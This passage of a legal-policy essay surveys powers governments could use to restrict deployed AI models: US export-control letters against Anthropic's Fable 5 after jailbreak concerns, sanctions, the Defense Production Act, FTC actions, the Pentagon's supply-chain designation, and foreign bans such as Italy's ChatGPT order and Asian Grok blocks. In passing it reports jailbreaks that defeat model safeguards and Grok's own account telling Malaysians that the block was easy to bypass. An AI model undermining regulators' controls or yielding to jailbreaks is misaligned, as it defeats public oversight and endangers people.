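Rozenshtein suggests that the government might be able to avoid the problem of release by treating the model's output as the controlled technology. Export rules cover equipment and software for cyberattacks, and information necessary to develop or use such items counts as technology. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for a foreign user, the answer might qualify. Anthropic would clearly have released it, since the user would have received it.

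This theory seems right for some answers. It would be odd if an engineer needed a licence to email a controlled design to a foreign client but could share the same design through a chatbot without one. The theory also addresses what worried officials, a flood of attack code, without any claim about the weights.

This argument does not fit the letter Lutnick sent, though. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that he restricted the two models by name, without mentioning individual outputs or saying which controlled items they might help someone build. A model that has not yet written an exploit offers at most potential access to one, which BIS has said is not a release. Most answers have nothing to do with attacks anyway. Rozenshtein accepts that dangerous answers alone would not justify a ban on all foreign use. The government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak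 to separate those answers from the rest, so that only a blanket ban would work as a precaution. That was what the two sides disagreed about.

Mayer Brown describes a broad reading of the letter and a narrower one, in which BIS was trying to address the models' offensive outputs, not claiming authority over AI models in general. If that was the aim, the department's wording went well beyond it.

### From release to export

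The third of the five claims is the most secure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Congress has by now accepted the bureau's power to treat such releases as exports.

The regulations treat a deemed export as going to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Releasing technology to a Canadian in Chicago, for example, counts as an export to Canada. To require a licence for that release, the department has to justify restricting exports of the technology to Canada.

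### Military intelligence and everyone else

The department has a decent answer for China and Russia. Anthropic had thought the first Mythos model too dangerous for general sale, and any military-intelligence service would want the model's hacking abilities. Mayer Brown, otherwise sceptical of the letter, accepts that the public record supports a finding of unacceptable risk.

Applying section 744.22 to Canada is harder to justify, because the section concerns users in a short list of countries and Lutnick applied it to the whole world. The best defence is that the section also covers *diversion*, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through somebody else. Anthropic knew its customers mainly by their email and IP addresses, so a Russian intelligence officer could easily have posed as a Canadian student. The department used this reasoning again when it relaxed the controls. According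 to the letter of 26 June, which Axios obtained, it assessed the models' "diversion risks" before clearing Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations.

But a Russian officer could equally have posed as an American. If the possibility of disguise justifies restricting every foreigner, it also justifies restricting everyone, which BIS has no power to do under the section. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of end use, "without precedent".

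Section 4817(b)(1) avoids this geographical problem, though it has a procedural one. It lets the department control an emerging technology for any destination, taking into account who will use it and where.

### Acting without a public process

On its face, section 4817(b)(1) seems to cover is-informed letters. The controls it allows include interim ones, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what these letters do.

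The same sentence limits those controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the president to run a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to decide which technologies are emerging and essential to national security. The process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American development of it, and whether they would work. It must also include a period for public notice and comment. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick wrote. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, a group of lawmakers asked him on 18 June whether the department had followed the process.

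The government could reply that Congress intended interim controls for emergencies, and that a power to act quickly is useless if the department must first wait for public comments. That argument has some merit, but the text describes only the control as interim and provides no faster way to identify the technology. The department might also argue that it had already identified a broader category that includes the models. Lutnick's critics would then ask which category that was and when the public had a chance to comment on it.

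Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave the fullest official account of the process at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need the same sign-off.

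This is a plausible description of section 744.22, since BIS has sent such letters for years without consulting the public. It does not answer the objection about section 4817, because the interagency process there concerns whether the technology qualifies for control, not licence applications. Section 744.22 allows a quick private letter but covers only a few countries, while section 4817 can reach every country but only after a public process. Lutnick needed to act quickly and reach every country, and citing both sections in the same letter does not obviously allow that.

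Kessler also defended the substance of the decision. Asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He told lawmakers that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and added that such assessments are CAISI's job, not the bureau's.

Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if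 they did not follow the voluntary review set up by the president's June order. That makes the letter a warning to other labs as well as a response to one jailbreak. Hoefer worries that each decision made this way becomes a precedent, and that the precedents can start to work like a rule without anyone having proposed one.

### Published software and free speech

Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published technology and software. The Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption because Fable 5 was available to the general public.

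The exemption fits Fable 5 rather badly, because Anthropic sold access to the model and never released the files. The argument for it is also hard to reconcile with the company's better argument, that using Fable 5 does not give anybody the model. If that is right, letting the public use the model did not publish it either. A lawyer can plead both arguments in the alternative, but a court that accepted one would have good reason to reject the other. The case for exempting an open-weight model is much stronger, because anyone can download it.

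The Berman Amendment to the statute behind most US sanctions sets a related limit by protecting "informational materials", such as books and films. This limit applies to section 4817(b), the provision that Lutnick cited, because the U.S. Code forbids the department to use that section to control technology described in section 1702(b), which contains the Berman Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay says that export-control law lacks this limit, which may be true of the regulations in general but is not true of this provision. A customer that sued over the order has argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials. The amendment makes exceptions for some exports controlled on national-security grounds, so it might protect a chatbot's essay on Proust but not its exploit code.

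The First Amendment underlies both exemptions. Hoefer writes that the lawsuits over encryption software in the 1990s settled that governments can control intangible code. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government may still regulate such code for what it does, but it has to justify the burden on expression.

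No appeals court has decided how this applies to a chatbot's answers. The government would argue that it was restricting a tool that can break into computers, and that any effect on speech was incidental. That argument is persuasive for exploit code, but much less so for everything else Fable 5 wrote in those three days, which the order also covered. An order limited to exploit code would have been easier to defend on free-speech grounds and would also have fit Rozenshtein's theory that the answers are the technology.

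### Three cases

Suppose that on 15 June, with the letter in force, Anthropic sends the weights of Mythos 5 to an engineer in Toronto. This is an export on any reading of the regulations, which cover transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so Anthropic would need a licence. The engineer's nationality makes no difference. Nor does it matter whether weights are more like source code or object code, since sending either abroad counts as an export.

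Now suppose the engineer is an Indian citizen on a work visa who handles the same weights at Anthropic's offices in California. Nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, showing her the weights is an export to India if they are technology, but not if they are object code. Object code is a set of instructions for a processor, whereas weights are values that a separate program looks up and multiplies, although both are long strings of numbers that no human can read. BIS classed weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to them is probably a release. The government would probably win this case, but it would have more trouble if the engineer had permission to open the files and never did, because potential access is not a release.

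The order affected such employees in practice. Mayer Brown noted that Lutnick's 26 June exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff covered Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. Because the two products share the same underlying model, for four days a foreign engineer could work on that model as Mythos 5 but, formally, not as Fable 5.

Finally, a Norwegian student at an American university might ask Fable 5 to explain a theorem. She sees no weights or source code. The explanation is not technology for anything on the control list, and even if it were an export, it would be to Norway, which section 744.22 does not cover. Under the bureau's past interpretation, Anthropic has provided a service and exported nothing. To win, the government would have to persuade a court that access to a model is itself a release and that the risk of diversion extends to every foreigner.

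If the student asks Fable 5 for a program that breaks into a particular company's server, and Fable 5 writes it, the program itself might be controlled, whichever tool produced it. Her nationality and what the program does would then matter. But the issue would be limited to that one answer, and would give the government no obvious reason to stop her from asking about theorems.

### What has changed since June

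The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS explicit power over remote access by amending the 2018 act to cover access to controlled items over a network. This includes access over the internet, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, which lists it as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown also described it as pending at the end of June. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

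Critics of the June letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power, since the House would have no reason to grant an authority that already existed. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors say that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access, so it may still do so implicitly (Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bureau's three advisory opinions are better evidence than the bill because they show what the agency thought.

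BIS has meanwhile acted on remote access without waiting for the Senate. The rule on chips and servers that it issued in November 2026 took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

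BIS attached the licence requirement to the movement of the physical chip, which it plainly can control, and made the requirement depend on who will use the chip remotely. It did not declare that renting a chip over the internet is an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services without overturning it. The same approach would be of little use against a model like Fable 5, because a foreigner can use the model without receiving any physical item.

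The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a measure on chips and servers. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists settles whether asking a hosted model a question is an export, so Anthropic's rivals still don't know whether the reasoning behind the June letter applies to them.

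The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, so the control list no longer has a specific entry for model weights. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could publish technical thresholds for dangerous models and place those models in 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then at least know what the thresholds were. Until BIS does something similar, its quickest way to restrict another model is to send another letter.

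## Other general powers that can stop a model

If a court rejected the export-control theory, American officials could still try general powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as imposing embargoes, directing war production or policing consumer fraud. Officials would have to adapt these powers to an AI model. LawAI's 2024 legal survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, listed emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) among the more promising. LawAI also thought robust oversight would almost certainly require new legislation.

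### Emergency economic powers

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An executive order can take effect the same day without a judge's prior approval.

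These powers reach an American developer mainly through its foreign customers. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review, so a president could plausibly stop a developer from selling hosted access there. An order covering every foreign customer would be much harder to defend, but if it survived a legal challenge, it could cause the same general shutdown as the June letter. IEEPA would pose little risk to a developer that sold only to verified Americans.

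Congress also barred the president from restricting personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or most "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment protects. According to the opinion in *Marland v. Trump*, Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988 partly because the government had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries.

Both exemptions helped defeat the first attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the video app, which had more than 100 million American users, according to the D.C. District Court. The Commerce Department then listed the banned business dealings, which included offering the app in app stores. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)*, TikTok's lawyers argued that the app's core function was transmitting personal communications and informational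 materials. The government replied that it was regulating commercial transactions, not the videos.

Judge Wendy Beetlestone, who heard the *Marland* case, was not persuaded by the government's description of the bans and found that the department lacked authority for them under IEEPA, according to ASIL Insights (2021). In the other case, the court treated both TikTok's content and its users' everyday data as protected, according to *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023). Congress eventually passed a separate law to force TikTok's sale, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

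These exemptions fit a chatbot less well than they fit TikTok. People on TikTok communicate with each other, whereas a Claude user is talking to a machine and often paying for it, so the personal-communication exemption probably doesn't apply. The Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions, also reads the informational-materials exemption as covering only works that already exist at the time of the transaction, and Claude's answers don't exist until a user asks for them. On that reading, the government could restrict the service but would have more trouble restricting the export of an essay Claude had already written. Published weights also exist before anyone downloads them, so open-weight developers have a better claim to the exemption than Anthropic does.

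### Rules on foreign technology suppliers

The Commerce Department has a related power over information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries", a list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It comes from a 2019 executive order that relies on IEEPA. The department can prohibit a transaction or attach conditions to it if an adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier and the transaction poses an unacceptable risk. The department's rules explicitly cover AI.

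The department first used this power to ban a particular company's products in June 2024, when it acted against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Kaspersky had to stop new US sales in July and updates at the end of September. Americans could legally keep software they had already installed, but an antivirus program soon becomes useless without updates. The same approach would work against the app of a Chinese AI company such as DeepSeek, because the app needs DeepSeek's servers. It would do much less against DeepSeek's downloadable models, which keep working without updates.

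The procedure is slower than an is-informed letter. The department normally sends the supplier an initial decision and gives it 30 days to respond. The final decision does not need court approval, but the supplier can sue afterwards.

None of this applies to Anthropic, an American company selling an American product. Harvard Law Review considered the 2019 order as an alternative basis for the June shutdown and rejected it, partly because the order was written for imports. To use the order against a domestic developer, officials would have to show that the developer was under an adversary's control. The single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos wouldn't be enough, because access to a model doesn't give the group control of the company.

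### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Unlike sanctions, it plainly applies to American companies. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, not to cut off anyone's access to the model.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that the Act clearly lets the government require a company to fill its orders first, which for Claude would put the Pentagon's requests at the front of the API queue. The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has rarely used it since,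 and the courts have hardly tested it, so its limits are uncertain.

The act could therefore cut off public access to a model as a side effect. If the Pentagon needed most of Anthropic's computing capacity during a war, an allocation order could reserve it, and Claude would be slow or unavailable for private customers. The Commerce Department's regulations also allow an allocation order to require a company to stop producing something.

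Using the act to switch off a dangerous model would be much harder to justify, because the act is meant to deal with shortages. The same regulations reserve allocation for cases in which the government cannot otherwise get enough of what it needs. Before controlling the general distribution of a material to civilians, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence. Officials worried about Fable 5 thought that too many people had it, which is the opposite of a shortage. The scarcity finding might not strictly apply to a hosted model, which may count as a service rather than a material, but an order that gives the model to nobody would still be an unusual form of allocation.

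Rozenshtein thinks demands become harder to defend the more they go beyond priority access to existing products. He points to the Supreme Court's decision striking down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which the government had justified by reading vast powers into ambiguous wording. He still thinks the government has a reasonable chance of defending some demands, because the allocation clause is so broad.

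No judge has to approve an order under the act. Refusing one is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, far less than under export-control law. A company that received an order would therefore probably comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. A company may also give in before any order arrives. Rozenshtein writes that Hegseth needed only a threat that was "credible enough to change behavior".

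The powers are temporary. Most of them were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress extended the act in a stopgap funding law, as ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports. The extension apparently runs out with the funding on 11 December. Trump was still using the act in October to try to increase petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft long-term renewal from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also end any control of a material's civilian distribution after one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days.

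### Consumer protection

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, so the FTC could clearly act against a developer that advertised safeguards it did not have. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh the injury. Both tests apply to American developers and to models in public use.

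The FTC has already made companies destroy AI models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that this was untrue for most users, and that Everalbum had trained its own facial-recognition technology on some of their photos. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos. The weight-loss company WW agreed to a similar term in 2022, after its Kurbo app collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial-recognition surveillance in its stores, and agreed to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms made from them.

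Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The rationale is that a company shouldn't profit from improperly obtained data, even after deleting it. The remedy makes sense for privacy violations but is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities. Fable 5 would have found just as many software flaws if Anthropic had obtained all its training data properly. All three companies also settled, so their cases didn't test whether the FTC could impose deletion on a developer that contested it, let alone one whose model has millions of users.

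The FTC is also slow. A case before its own administrative judge often takes more than a year, and the company can then appeal to a federal court. To act faster, the commission can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction, but it must show that it is likely to win. Its orders must be specific too. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a laboratory to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the order did not identify what the laboratory had to stop doing. A command to make a model reasonably safe would have the same defect. An order to stop advertising a safeguard that doesn't work would be easier to defend, but it would leave the model online.

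The 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI has not reached the stage at which the commission could ask for either. The FTC sent the companies demands for documents on 14 October, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises Curi's report. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for records on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. This information came from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation.

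On 26 October the commission went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands gather evidence and do not restrict any model. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is looking for differences between what the companies promised and what they did, which would be the easiest kind of case for it to prove. The commission has also been somewhat reluctant to restrict AI products. In December 2025 it cancelled its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

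State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and can ask state judges for injunctions. A judge can grant an emergency injunction within days, occasionally within hours. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a cease-and-desist letter to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images that its Grok chatbot had made of real people without their consent. Such a letter is a warning that the state may sue and, unlike a court order, is not legally binding.

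Lawsuits under these laws have taken AI services offline. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, who can sue under the same California statute as Bonta, sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to "undress" people in photographs. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. The sites had very few legal uses, so a complete shutdown was easy to justify. A judge asked to stop Claude or ChatGPT would have to consider everyone who uses it for homework or accounting, and would probably prefer to block one function. A state injunction could still affect users elsewhere, since a developer might find it easier to change the product for everyone than to run a separate version for California.

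### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a different kind of power, the government's control over what it buys. The label followed the dispute over contract terms, in which Hegseth insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose.

The department used two statutes. According to a brief filed by Anthropic (2026), they were section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which the company challenged in California, and section 4713 of title 41, which it challenged in Washington.

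Section 4713 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's information systems and from related work done by contractors. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the requirements. The agency head must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but in an urgent case the agency can act immediately and hear the supplier later. No court approves the exclusion beforehand, and the supplier has 60 days to challenge it.

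In Anthropic's case the process took days. Hegseth signed his determination on 3 March, the company received notice the next day, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The courts have reached opposite results so far. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under section 3252. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reported that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and Hegseth had acted arbitrarily. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the department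 could not be sure the model would perform as needed. The court also rejected the retaliation argument, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

According to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

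None of this stopped the public from using Claude. On 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to a Congressional Research Service report described by MeriTalk (2026). But Hegseth's original announcement went much further than the statutes, declaring that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted by Xinhua). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military and host Claude. If they had followed the announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost much of the infrastructure it needs to serve anyone.

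The Pentagon excluded Claude because the model's restrictions might stop it from doing what the military wanted, while the Commerce Department acted in June because it thought Fable 5's restrictions were too easy to get around. A developer that strengthened its safeguards to satisfy the Commerce Department could therefore make itself less acceptable to the Pentagon.

### Italy's privacy orders

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to stop a popular chatbot. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can temporarily or permanently forbid a company to process personal data. The authority doesn't need a court's permission, though the company can appeal to a court. A chatbot can hardly run without processing its users' data, so a ban on processing effectively bans the service.

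On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about real people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors the next day. On 11 April the Garante said it would lift the order if OpenAI explained its data use, let people object to it, offered ways to correct or delete false information, and added an age check. OpenAI restored access on 28 April.

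Italians got round the block almost immediately. Some used a VPN, and an independent developer launched PizzaGPT, a website that passed users' questions to OpenAI's model through the API. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered as interest in tools for bypassing it rose.

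The dispute probably ended quickly because the conditions were clear and OpenAI could meet them without retraining its model. The order had little to do with whether ChatGPT was dangerous in ways unrelated to privacy, so a model that respected everybody's privacy but helped people write malware would have passed.

In late January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the response completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, with no fixed end date. It also opened an investigation but did not publish a list of conditions like the one it had given OpenAI. DeepSeek was unlikely to ask for one because it denied being subject to Italian law.

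DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. At that point, the app reportedly still worked for people who had already installed it, and so did the website. Anyone with suitable hardware could also download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them privately without sending data to China, which avoided most of the privacy problem that concerned the Garante.

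An Italian regulator would find it harder to repeat the 2023 order against a large American developer today. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so each national authority could act on its own. It has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which normally puts the Irish authority in charge. Other countries' authorities can still take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months.

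### The Grok blocks

In January 2026 several Asian governments blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January, under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had already sent two notices to the social network X and to xAI under the country's main communications law, and found that their answers relied too heavily on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok in the middle of the month, citing cybercrime and child protection.

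These governments could block access without xAI's help by telling internet providers and app stores to cut it off. No court had to approve the blocks beforehand. A content law is a more direct tool than a privacy law here, because the governments wanted to stop the illegal images themselves.

All three governments wanted better safeguards and restored access once X promised or introduced them. The Philippine block lasted about a week and the Malaysian one 12 days. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, after about three weeks, and warned that it would reinstate it if the violations resumed. By then, X had restricted image generation and stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Many governments were pressing X at the same time, including those of Britain and several American states, so it is hard to know how much the blocks contributed to these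 changes.

The blocks were easy to evade. The Malaysian one interfered with the system that translates web addresses into servers' numerical addresses. Users can get round this by changing a setting or using a VPN. Grok was also part of X, which remained available, and the Grok account there kept replying to Malaysians. One reply described the block as lightweight and easy to bypass.

### How the powers compare

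| Power | Who decides | What triggers it | How fast | Court approval first? | Does it reach a US developer's public model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | President | A foreign threat, after declaring an emergency | Same day | No | Mainly its foreign users |
| Foreign-supplier rules | Commerce Department | Risky technology from a foreign adversary | Usually months | No | No |
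| Defense Production Act | President and delegated agencies | A defence need, usually with a shortage | Days | No | Yes, but it fits a safety ban badly |
| FTC | The commission | Unfair or deceptive practices | Months or years; days or weeks with an injunction | For an injunction | Yes |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general | Similar practices | Days or weeks for an injunction | Yes | Yes, at least for users in the state |
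| Supply-chain exclusion | Head of an agency | A risk to that agency's systems | Days | No | No, only government work |
| EU privacy orders | National data-protection authority | Unlawful use of personal data | Same day | No | Yes, for users in that country |
| National content blocks | Communications regulator or ministry | Illegal content | Days | No | Yes, but users can evade them |

Suppose an American company sells a model only to verified Americans. It obtained its training data legally and described its safeguards honestly. Two weeks after launch, a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets the model to give reliable help with making a dangerous virus. A sanctions order would have no foreign customer to target, and powers that depend on a foreign supplier or a shortage would not apply. The Pentagon could stop using the model, but everyone else would still have it. The FTC could argue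 that selling such a model is unfair, though it would be using a law about injury to consumers to prevent a danger to the general public.

A state attorney general might have the best chance of stopping the model, by asking a judge to treat it as a public nuisance. The judge would have to weigh a disputed biological risk within days, probably with little technical help, and might refuse the request.

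## Powers written specifically for AI

A law written for AI could deal with the virus model more directly. The legislature would already have made help with biological weapons a reason to stop a model, and specified who can give the order and what that official has to show. A court could check the order against those criteria without having to decide whether a virus counts as a consumer injury. The developer could also test its model against the criteria before launch.

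US federal law contains no such power. The president's executive order of 2 June only set up voluntary reviews. By late June, the administration had not published their procedures, standards or definitions, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The firm also doubts that the reviews are really voluntary, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order. Developers therefore have good reason to seek the government's approval, even without published standards.

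The European Union, China and South Korea have all enacted powers over AI that is already in use. The EU's are the most detailed.

### The EU's ladder

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The Commission's AI Office handles most of this enforcement. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which means roughly that its advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks and keep the model secure.

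If the Commission suspects a problem, it can take progressively stronger steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying. It has to state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the API or by other technical means, including access to source code.
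3. Under Article 93, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests any measures. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.
4. Also under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

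These requests are in practice orders, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose the same fines for withholding information or refusing access to the model, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

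The Commission can skip steps, including the dialogue. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall carries only the general condition that measures be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article lets the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a better safeguard. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

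Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product law. The Commission must explain its grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act before hearing the developer, but must then do so as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, to delay other parts of the Act, but not the start of these powers. The Commission does not appear to have announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model in the four months since the powers took effect.

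The delay concerned the Act's rules for high-risk *systems*, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of those rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National authorities enforce these rules and can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system. High capability alone does not make a model a high-risk system. If a bank used Claude to decide who gets a loan, a national authority could act against the bank's system even if the Commission took no action against the model itself.

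### China, South Korea and Vietnam

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators warn a provider and order it to correct a violation. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. They do not need a court's permission. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

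The measures apply only to services for the public in China, so a company can keep developing a suspended model or use it internally. But the rules a provider can violate go well beyond safety. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, and requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". A regulator could lawfully suspend a chatbot over its answers about the Communist Party. The criteria are set in advance, but they are too broad for a developer to predict reliably what will get its model suspended.

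A separate Chinese regulation, in force since January 2023, covers deepfakes and other synthetic media. If regulators find that a service poses a relatively large information-security risk, they can require the provider to suspend new accounts, information updates or other related services until it has removed the danger.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Under Article 40, the science ministry can investigate suspected breaches of this duty and certain others, and order the company to stop or correct the breach.

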